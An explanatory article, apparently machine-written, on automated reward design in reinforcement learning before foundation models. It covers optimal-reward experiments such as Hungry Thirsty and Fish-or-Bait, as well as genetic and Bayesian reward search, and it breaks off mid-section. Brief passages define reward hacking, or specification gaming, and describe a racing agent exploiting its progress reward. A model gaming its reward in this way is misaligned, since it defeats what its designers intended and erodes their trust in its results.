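# Automated reward design before foundation models: how reward functions were searched for, evolved, learned and derived

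## Reward functions and what it means to design them automatically

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, a numerical signal. A reward function is the rule that calculates the reward at each step from the agent's situation and action. A person usually writes this rule, but in automated reward design another program produces it by searching through possible rules, evolving them, calculating them from some other description of the task, or inferring them from what people do. Researchers built such programs from 1991 to 2022, before language models began to write reward code in 2023.

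### A grid with food and water

Hungry Thirsty, a toy world that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto published in 2009, is enough to introduce the basic terms. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a version on a four-by-four grid. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between squares. The agent lives for 200 steps, and on each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food when the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking works only at the water, and afterwards thirst has a 10% chance of returning on each step. The designer wants the agent to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

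The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. Here it consists of the agent's square, whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes 64 states for any one placement of the food and water. The agent's actions are moving, eating and drinking. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The most obvious reward function for this task gives 1 on every step when the agent is not hungry and 0 on all the others.

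The agent learns to maximise a sum of rewards over time, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the current step, r₁ is the reward on the next, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight; with γ = 0.8 it keeps 11%. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. Suppose two agents are both hungry and thirsty, and one is at the water while the other is at the food. Neither will receive a reward on its next step. But under a sensible policy, the state of the agent at the water has the higher value, because the other agent must walk to the water and back before it can eat. Many learning algorithms estimate such values from experience and shift the policy towards actions that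 lead to high ones.

A sparse reward function rarely gives a reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while a dense one gives informative numbers at most steps. Sparse rewards often match the designer's aim exactly but are often hard to learn from. In the grid, an agent that starts by moving at random gets no reward until it happens to try eating at the food while it is not thirsty. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds extra reward to guide learning, such as a small bonus for not being thirsty, at the risk of changing which policy is best. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly without doing what its designer wanted. DeepMind (2020) called this "specification gaming" and attributed it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

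### Designing a reward by hand

Reward designers usually write a first version of the reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes reward design in three well-known projects. For the board game Go, DeepMind's researchers could use about the simplest reward possible, which was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's team used a weighted sum of many game signals, with the signals and weights chosen by Dota experts. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran about ten times slower and stalled partway. For the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony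 AI's team rewarded its agent for progress around the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting walls and losing grip. The team then saw that the agent had learned to stay behind fast opponents, because following them earned plenty of progress reward without the risk of a crash, so it added a reward for overtaking.

How common is this way of working? Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them, or 92%, had used trial and error to refine their most recent one. Much of the judging was by eye: 18 had watched the agent after training and 12 during it, while 15 had plotted some measure of performance. Fifteen had started from intuition about how the agent would learn, and just as many from a reward function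 that somebody else had written. (Respondents could tick several answers.)

The survey does not support a second figure that often accompanies the 92%. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on language models that write reward code, cites it for the claim that 89% of respondents called their rewards suboptimal. Booth and colleagues asked whether respondents had observed "suboptimal behavior" in the agent after training, and again allowed several answers. Thirteen respondents ticked that performance had levelled off too low and that they had changed the reward. Eleven ticked that it had levelled off and that they had changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward, and four answered no. The 89% probably comes from the 31 yes ticks out of 35, which is a share of ticks and not of people. Since four of the 24 respondents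 answered no, at most 20, or 83%, can have seen the problem, assuming those four ticked nothing else.

The sample is also small, and half the people in it worked on robotics, so the 92% is only a rough indication for the field. However, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review led by W. Bradley Knox, found the same practice throughout published research on self-driving cars.

Even experts often do poorly when they design reward functions by trial and error. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to work on the Hungry Thirsty task. Each had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for every combination of hunger and thirst. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of participants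 shaped theirs. Only 47% submitted a reward function whose best policy still solved the task when food and water were in opposite corners.

The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to rank the four conditions by how good each one looked on its own, even though the agent adds up rewards over time. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the farthest it can be in the small grid. A trip there earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps out, 1 on each of roughly ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. That totals about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way out.

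### Two functions and two loops

The participants in that exercise worked with two functions. The agent learned from the four numbers, and the number of steps without hunger measured how good it was once trained. The fitness function is the measure a designer uses to judge a trained agent. Papers also call it the objective reward, the extrinsic reward or the task metric. The agent never has to receive it, and an agent with a short life or limited abilities may reach higher fitness by training on a different function.

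Once the two functions are separate, reward design becomes an optimisation problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* credits the distinction to Singh, Lewis and Barto's 2009 paper and writes the problem like this:

R* ∈ argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[F(A_M(R))]

In the formula, R is a candidate reward function proposed during the search. A_M is a learning procedure that trains an agent on R in the environment M. F is the fitness function, which scores the trained agent, and E averages the score over random variation in training and testing. R* is a candidate from the set 𝓡 with the highest average score. Ma and colleagues add the practical condition that the search can submit a policy to F and get a score back but has no other access to F. The score alone does not show what was wrong with the reward.

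A program that solves this problem by search needs four things.

The search space, 𝓡, is the set of reward functions that the program can produce. In one experiment on Hungry Thirsty, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take nine values. That gives 6,561 combinations, of which they kept 5,196 after discarding those that plainly rewarded the wrong behaviour. A fifth number with nine possible values would have multiplied the number of combinations by nine.

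The program also needs a way to propose candidates, which the formula does not specify. The program can try every member of the search space, make random changes to the best candidates so far, or calculate the direction in which a small change would raise the score.

Training an agent on one candidate is the inner loop. In the same experiment, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each candidate, because chance affects each agent's results, and they trained each agent for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. Evaluating one candidate therefore took 4 million steps, in a world with sixteen or thirty-six squares.

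The last component is the score, normally the fitness of the trained agents. The outer loop is the process that proposes candidates, collects their scores and uses them to propose better ones. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) describe an outer loop of this kind for the whole of reinforcement learning, which uses evaluations of trained agents to revise the choice of algorithm and settings as well as the reward.

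Design by hand has the same structure, with the designer's ideas as the search space and much of the scoring done by eye. Automation therefore removes less human judgement than the name suggests. A person still writes the fitness function, and in most methods before 2023 a person also decided which quantities a reward could depend on. If the fitness function has a loophole, a search over rewards can produce agents that exploit it.

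Some methods depart from this scheme. Gradient methods can adjust the reward while the agent is still learning, so the two loops run at the same time. Methods that derive a reward from a plan or a logical formula may do no search and rely on a proof that the reward is correct. Methods that infer a reward from a person's demonstrations score each candidate by how well it explains what the person did.

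### The period from 1991 to 2022

Evolved rewards date back to at least 1991. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes how David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved a population of agents that inherited their rewards with mutations, so the rewards could improve over generations along with behaviour. The period before foundation models ends in 2023, when Eureka and similar systems began using language models to write reward code, though older methods have continued since. For example, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a search over twelve numbers in a fixed reward formula, with no language model involved.

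The main families, dated by an early or defining work in each, are these:

- 1991: Ackley and Littman evolve agents that inherit their rewards.
- 1999: Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell show how to shape a reward without changing the best policy, the basis for many rewards derived from plans and abstractions.
- 2000: Ng and Russell publish algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.
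- 2009: Singh, Lewis and Barto search exhaustively through the numbers in a small reward function.
- 2010: Scott Niekum, Barto and Lee Spector evolve rewards as small programs.
- 2010: Jonathan Sorg, Lewis and Singh improve a reward by gradient ascent while the agent is acting.
- 2017: Paul Christiano and colleagues learn a reward function from people's preferences between behaviours.
- 2018: Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduce reward machines, which track progress on a task as a series of stages and pay reward on the moves between them.
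- 2019: Aleksandra Faust, Anthony Francis and Dar Mehta tune the numbers in hand-written reward formulas on a large scale.
- 2023: Language models begin to write reward functions as code.

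## Why an agent may do better with a reward that differs from its designer's goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether the obvious reward for an agent, the measure its designer will judge it by, is also the best one to train it on. They took the question from biology. Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, yet animals enjoy many other things, such as eating and play. If evolution is the designer and reproductive success is the fitness function, then pleasure and pain are a reward function that spread because animals learning from it left more descendants.

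### The optimal reward problem

The formal version is the optimisation problem described earlier, except that chance now picks the environment M from a distribution P. An agent A spends its whole life in M, learning from one reward r out of its search space R_A. That life leaves a history h, the complete record of what the agent observed and did, and F scores the history:

r* = argmax over r in R_A of E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

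The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for agent A living in environment M with reward r, and E averages over environments and over chance events within each life. F scores the agent's whole life, including the mistakes it makes while learning, so a reward can score higher just by making the agent learn faster. The reward also has to work in every environment that P may produce, so it can encode only what those environments have in common, and the agent must learn the rest.

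A fitness-based reward gives one value for events that raise fitness and a lower value for everything else. If R_A includes the fitness-based rewards, r* can't do worse than any of them, because it is the best reward in R_A. Experiments have to test whether it does better.

Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), restates the problem for a human designer and a single environment. The restatement is just as general, since a distribution of environments is equivalent to one environment that begins by picking among them at random. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also separates the designer from the agent, and allows for a designer who can observe things the agent cannot.

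### Hungry Thirsty, searched exhaustively

The original Hungry Thirsty world is a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divide it into four rooms. For each life, the program puts food in one random corner and water in another, where they stay. Eating, drinking and thirst follow the same rules as in the four-by-four version, and fitness again counts the steps without hunger, so water adds nothing to it. The agent lives for 75,000 steps without a restart.

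The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

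Singh and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on hunger and thirst. Each reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of being hungry or not and thirsty or not. They allowed a limited set of values for each number, which gave 3,240 candidate rewards, and tested them all. For each candidate, they simulated many lives and averaged the fitness, repeated this over a coarse grid of settings of α and ε, and kept the best average, so that no candidate would lose merely because one learning rate suited it badly. Exhaustive search takes a lot of computation, but unlike more selective searches it covers the whole space, so the experimenters could also see how fitness changed around the best reward.

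The best reward was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row gives a higher reward for being thirsty, which looks backwards but probably matters little. The agent is rarely in either of those conditions, and it gets the 1.0 only when thirst returns just as it eats, which it cannot control. The average reward for a successful bite is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55.

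In the top row, which matters more, a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 on every step when it is also thirsty. Singh and colleagues plotted the best fitness they found for each size of this thirst penalty. Fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04, and every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty above zero.

A penalty for thirst helps the agent even though fitness ignores water. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking has no immediate effect on the reward, so the agent finds out that drinking is useful only if it drinks, reaches the food before thirst returns, and eats. An agent that wanders for 50 steps has about a 0.5% chance of still not being thirsty at the end. Even after a success, Q-learning passes the value of eating back along the path only gradually, from each state to the one before it. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward on the next step, so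 the agent learns to drink without having to find the food first.

The penalty must also stay small. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so at 0.04 per step it avoids about 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the reward for a single step without hunger. If the penalty were ten times as large, a drink would be worth as much as eight such steps. Singh and colleagues found rewards that kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the winning reward did, but those agents ate too rarely. The winning reward also gives a small negative value for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent gains nothing by staying at the water. In contrast, a reward from Booth and colleagues' study gave 0.3 for that condition.

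Part of the improvement comes from using negative rewards, whether or not they depend on thirst. The plainest reward, a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly, and Singh and colleagues suggest this is because it doesn't push the agent to explore. All the Q estimates start between −0.001 and 0.001. If a hungry step gives a reward of −0.05 and α is 0.1, trying an action once lowers its estimate by about 0.005. The estimate is then below those of the untried actions, so the agent tries one of them next. A reward of 0 for hunger doesn't have this effect. The thirst penalty should therefore be compared with the best fitness-based reward that may use negative numbers, and it beat that too.

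Food and water change location from one lifetime to the next, so the reward cannot encode where the agent should go. It encodes that water is worth having, which is true in every lifetime, and the agent learns a route between the two corners.

Hungry Thirsty has remained a test-bed. Researchers evolved reward programs on it in 2010, *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) used it to compare methods that learn a reward during training, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used it to study how 11 people chose between candidate rewards.

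### Boxes: a reward for opening them before there is food

The thirst penalty concerns something the agent needs in order to eat, but a second 2009 experiment in the same grid produced a reward that looks more like play. Two boxes stand in random corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat any food inside during that step, because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box has a 10% chance of closing again on each step. Fitness is the number of meals eaten.

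In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that half can raise its fitness directly.

Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards that depended on hunger and on the state of the two boxes. A longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), lists the winners in full:

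| Agent | Boxes | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten | both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten | one open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

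Both rewards favour the half-open state, which an agent can reach only by opening a box. In the step condition, the agent loses 0.01 in that state instead of 0.05, and this small difference is enough to make it spend the foodless half of its life going to boxes and opening them. When food appears at step 10,000, the agent immediately starts eating at almost its full rate, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

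The winning reward is also higher for a meal when both boxes are open, and the agent learns to run back and forth between them. On average, an open box closes after ten steps, and the walk to the other box takes fewer. The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waits beside one box.

These experiments were more demonstrations than tests, because Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running between the boxes would be a good strategy, and picked the allowed reward values after some experience with the task. The search found how much reward to give for opening a box, but people had already decided that the reward could depend on the state of the boxes.

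The results of Singh and colleagues count against well-known advice in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which is to use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve and not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this sensible for people who write rewards by hand. But the rewards their search found contain knowledge about how to get food, and these rewards raise fitness. The researchers think "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" rewards differ only in degree, by how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness. Opening an empty box is further from a meal than eating is, but rewarding either one raises fitness.

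Potential-based shaping could not have had the same effect, because a bonus for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. Potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, and for agents like these they are equivalent to giving Q different starting values, whose influence fades as the agent learns.

### A reward that reverses the designer's preferences

Sorg examined how far the best reward can depart from the designer's goal, using a grid called Fish-or-Bait in which the designer values each fish eaten at 1 and each worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy, because the agent can find the worm supply and stay there. To catch a fish, it must pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it, and each further fish requires another worm. Sorg varied the length of the agent's life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length.

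A Q-learning agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has time to learn but too little time left to make the learning worthwhile. For those lifetimes, the best reward function gave a high reward for eating worms and a heavy penalty for eating fish, even though the designer values fish more. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best function rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms. The designer mildly likes worms, but the penalty stopped the agent from eating its bait. An agent trained on the designer's own values switched to fishing only when its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

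For lives of up to 25,000 steps, where the result is most striking, the best reward improved only slightly on the designer's values. Beyond 40,000 steps, the penalty on worms added a steady 450 or so, while the best totals were in the thousands. Sorg also let the baseline add any constant between −1 and 1 to all its rewards, so the exploration effect seen in Hungry Thirsty cannot explain the difference.

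The best reward also depended on the agent, even with the same designer's goal and the same world. When Sorg raised ε, the agent made more random moves and ate more of its bait by accident, and fishing became worthwhile only over longer lifetimes.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed a general explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Practical agents are bounded, meaning that they plan only a few steps ahead, remember too little, or use a crude model of the world. A bounded agent that pursues the designer's goal directly will fall short in ways that depend on its limits, and a different reward, chosen to suit those limits, can push its behaviour back towards what the designer wanted.

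To make the claim precise, they sorted agents by the reward they learn from and by everything else about their design, such as learning rate or planning depth:

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the designer's reward | A: conventional agent | B | C |
| Learns from the best available reward | D | E: best agent the designer could really build | F: best possible agent |

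Moving right or down in the table can never lower performance, because each move gives the designer more options. The substantial claim is that E often beats B, so even a designer who has tuned every feasible setting can still gain by changing the reward. Finding the best feasible settings is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with D instead. They therefore don't show how much of each gain could have come from tuning a conventional agent better, without changing its reward.

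The clearest case is a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and as soon as the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square. It learns a model of the world by counting what has followed each action, then plans with no limit on how far ahead it looks. But the model includes only what the agent can currently observe, so it does not record where the agent has just been.

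Sorg and colleagues gave this agent a reward with two parts:

R = β_E φ_E + β_c φ_c, with φ_c = 1 − 1/c

The first feature, φ_E, is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. In the second, c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same observed state. An action it took on the previous step earns 0, one from two steps ago earns 0.5, and one from ten steps ago earns 0.9. The search set the two weights, β_E and β_c. Each agent ran for 200,000 steps, and the results are averages over 200 runs:

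| Agent | β_E | β_c | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random moves | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 |

The conventional agent does about 700 times worse than random movement. Once it has found a worm, its model predicts that food may turn up in the same place again, so it keeps trying there, but the next worm is always in another corridor. In the 2010 version with lives of 10,000 steps, this agent ate an average of 1.09 worms, so it typically found one and then got stuck. The recency reward makes a place less attractive the more recently the agent has tried it, so the agent goes round the corridors systematically. With this reward, the agent reaches about two thirds of the rate of the unbounded agent, which keeps track of the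 corridors it has checked.

Some of this gain comes from extra memory. To calculate c, the reward function has to record when the agent last took each action, and the conventional agent has no such record. The reward brings that memory into the agent's decisions without any change to the planner's small, faulty model. But the experiment does not separate the effect of a different goal from that of the added information.

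Agents with other limits needed different rewards. In the Dark Room world, the agent cannot tell two neighbouring squares apart, and the conventional agent keeps walking in and out of the room on the same side. The search could also use a feature measuring how badly the agent's model had been predicting. The best reward gave this feature a large negative weight, so the agent avoided the room and took the long way round. Its rate rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 achieved by the best agent that avoids the room.

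The same kind of reward worked in a second world, where a fan blows the agent away from its food. When Sorg and colleagues rounded the weights to 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for trying new actions, and used them in both worlds, performance barely changed. This is modest evidence that such a reward fits the agent's weakness and not just the details of one map, though both maps are small and share most of their rules.

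The last experiment used Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-part arm must swing its tip above a line. Adding the height of the tip to the reward helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

Evolution may have compensated for limits in a similar way. Singh and colleagues cite Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued in 2006 that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, but that creatures without that understanding do better if they also want food and sex for their own sake. Sorg gives their example of people who stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. The fear can protect them, because people are poor at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal.

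### Does an unbounded agent gain nothing?

If a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps by making up for an agent's limits, an agent without limits should not need one. Sorg and colleagues conjectured this. Their paper states the conjecture for agents E and F, apparently by mistake, since the reasoning applies to C and F, the pair named in Sorg's thesis. The thesis no longer treats it as a conjecture. It defines an agent without limits as one that can choose freely among all possible ways of acting on a history. The best of these by the designer's measure is already the best possible agent, so no reward can improve on it.

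The converse is therefore true but of little use, because no real agent is unbounded in this sense. Even slow learning counts as a limit. The Q-learners in Hungry Thirsty and Boxes could in principle have learned the best policy from a simple fitness-based reward, given a long enough life in an unchanging world, but their lifetimes were too short. It is more useful to ask how the benefit changes as the limits loosen.

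Sorg and colleagues tested this in the corridor world, now with the worm always visible. They had the agent plan a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9, and searched for the best recency reward at each depth. An agent may need to look 8 steps ahead to see that a worm is worth walking to. If it plans fewer steps, it sometimes finds no reward in that range and picks a move at random.

The new reward made no difference at planning depth 0, where the agent ignores its reward because it does not plan, or at depths 8 and 9, where the conventional agent was already acting optimally. At the depths in between it helped, and at some of them it improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning. The results at both extremes follow from the set-up, so the experiment's main contribution is the size of the gain at intermediate depths. Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to rise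 and fall in the same way under other limits on the agent, but this is the only one of the five experiments that covered the full range from no ability to full ability.

Short-sighted planning can also be improved with a leaf-evaluation heuristic, long used in chess programs, which adds an estimate of the value beyond the last step of the plan. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that every such heuristic has an equivalent potential-based shaping reward, and vice versa. They also showed that if limited depth is the agent's only problem, the best reward does no better than the best heuristic. General rewards have an advantage when the agent also makes other errors, for example by sampling a few possible futures instead of considering them all. These errors occur throughout the plan, and a reward can correct for them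 at every step, while the heuristic acts only at the end.

All these comparisons leave out the effort of finding the reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) called such a gain "weak mitigation", meaning that a better reward exists, however much effort it takes to find. "Strong mitigation" requires that an agent that spends part of its computing time improving its reward beat one that spends the same total time pursuing the designer's reward.

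In a small foraging world, when agents had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, those that searched for a reward did better than those that used the designer's reward. With more time, planning deeper with the designer's reward worked better, and at a depth of 11 the conventional agent acted optimally. This is the same pattern as before, but here the comparison includes the time spent searching for a reward.

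Bratman and colleagues then tried the board game Othello, where no agent could plan to the end of the game. Improving the reward by a gradient method nearly doubled the time per move at the most demanding settings, but agents that used the method still scored higher than conventional agents given the same time per move. They could adjust their rewards over 30,000 games against one fixed opponent, while the conventional agents carried nothing over from one game to the next.

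## Searching for the numbers in a fixed reward formula

In the experiments on hunger, boxes and worms, people wrote the form of the reward and a program searched for the numbers. A reward template is a formula of this kind, with numbers left open for the search to fill in. The most common template is a weighted sum:

R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₙfₙ

Each feature f measures something about the current step, such as the agent's speed or its distance from a wall. Its weight θ sets how much reward or penalty the feature contributes. A template can also be a neural network of fixed shape that takes the features as inputs. The numbers to search for are then the strengths of the network's connections.

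Singh and colleagues could test every candidate because their agents' environment had only 36 squares. Training a simulated robot on one candidate can take hours, so most researchers have used methods that choose new candidates based on the scores of earlier ones.

### Two search methods on one small problem

Imagine a robot that carries parcels across a cluttered room. Its designer judges it by the percentage of trips it completes, and writes this template:

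R = θ₁ × progress + θ₂ × clearance

Progress is the distance the robot has just moved towards its destination, and clearance is its distance from the nearest obstacle. If θ₂ is too small, the robot cuts corners and crashes, and if θ₂ is too large, the robot stays in the middle of the room, where clearance is highest.

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random candidates and trains an agent on each. Suppose four candidates get these (invented) scores:

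| Candidate | θ₁ | θ₂ | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% |

The algorithm discards C and D and keeps A and B as parents. In crossover, each child takes some numbers from one parent and some from the other. One child gets θ₁ from A and θ₂ from B, which makes (0.9, 0.4), and the other gets the remaining numbers, (0.5, 0.1). Mutation then adds a little random noise, giving perhaps (0.95, 0.35) and (0.45, 0.12). The algorithm trains an agent on each child. If the agents complete 72% and 69% of their trips, the two children become the parents of the next generation. The algorithm repeats these steps until the scores stop rising or the computing budget runs out.

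Gaussian-process bandit optimisation instead builds a statistical model of how fitness depends on the numbers. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer can fix θ₁ at 1 and search for θ₂ alone. Suppose the model starts out expecting 40% everywhere, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 20 points. It also assumes that similar weights give similar fitness, with this correlation between the scores at θ and θ′:

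k(θ, θ′) = exp(−(θ − θ′)² / (2 × 0.2²))

The correlation is 0.61 for weights 0.2 apart and almost zero for weights 0.8 apart.

The program trains agents at θ₂ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.9, and they complete 60% and 30% of their trips. The first result is 20 points above expectation. At θ₂ = 0.3, which is 0.2 away, the model therefore raises its prediction by 0.61 × 20, or about 12 points, to 52%. The uncertainty there falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.61²), or about 16 points. A common rule is to add the prediction and the uncertainty and to try the weight with the highest sum:

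| θ₂ | Predicted fitness | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58 | 9 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 52 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 20 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 16 | 50 |

The program picks 0.3 rather than 0.2, which has the better prediction, because the prediction for 0.3 is less certain. If the new agent completes 70% of its trips, the program updates its model and picks 0.4 next. This method uses every past result, including failures, so it often needs fewer training runs than a genetic algorithm. But it assumes that fitness changes smoothly with the weights.

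### Artificial creatures and small robots

Ackley and Littman used no fitness function. Their simulated creatures lived in a shared world with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and those that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was, and this network's connections stayed fixed for life. The action network chose movements, and its inherited connections were only a starting point for learning. After each step, the action network learned from the change in the evaluation, with a rise acting as reward and a fall as punishment. Useful evaluations spread because they helped creatures survive and reproduce.

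Populations that combined evolution with learning survived longer than populations with only one of the two. The template was flexible, since a network can respond to combinations of its inputs in ways a weighted sum cannot. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) explored the same idea in further simulations and argued that an animal's way of evaluating its actions must evolve along with the actions.

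In the 2000s Kenji Doya's group in Japan moved this work onto real robots. Its Cyber Rodent was a two-wheeled robot 22 centimetres long, with a camera and a magnetic jaw for picking up battery packs. Two robots could "mate" by exchanging their parameters over an infrared link. In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) put three Cyber Rodents in a pen six metres by five with battery packs and four obstacles. They fixed the extrinsic rewards, which covered recharging, mating and avoiding collisions, and used evolution to set intrinsic rewards for what the robots saw.

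Uchibe and Doya's learning algorithm maximised the intrinsic reward and treated the extrinsic rewards as constraints that the robot had to satisfy, rather than adding the two together. Robots that maximised the intrinsic reward without these constraints just wandered about. With the constraints, evolution found rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which encouraged the robots to approach both. In one setting, all three robots had learned to forage after about 130 minutes. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, a 2025 paper on walking robots, also combines constraints with automatic adjustment of reward weights, which engineers call gains.

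*Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2008) evolved a shaping reward together with the learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate and discount factor. It used potential-based shaping, so a bad candidate could slow learning but not change which policy was best. One test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

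In *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Elfwing (2007) reports that the best solution improved initial performance more than tenfold and reached reliable policies more than 60 times faster. These figures combine the effects of the reward and the learning settings, so they do not show how much the reward contributed. The two also affected each other. Where good shaping rewards evolved, so did small values of λ, the setting that controls how far back along its path an agent spreads the credit for a reward. An agent that gets useful rewards along the way has less need to pass credit back from the end.

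Elfwing also copied the best solution for a foraging task from simulation to a real Cyber Rodent, which learned about as well as the simulated one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis call the co-evolution study the closest to their own search for optimal rewards.

A later experiment from Doya's institute shows how far evolved weights can differ from what a designer would write. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, gave simulated creatures a template with two terms:

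R = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (size of movement)

The researchers expected a positive weight for food and a negative one for movement, because movement uses energy. Each child inherited its parent's weights with random changes, mostly small but occasionally large. A creature's energy and age determined its chance of dying, and its energy also determined its chance of having a child.

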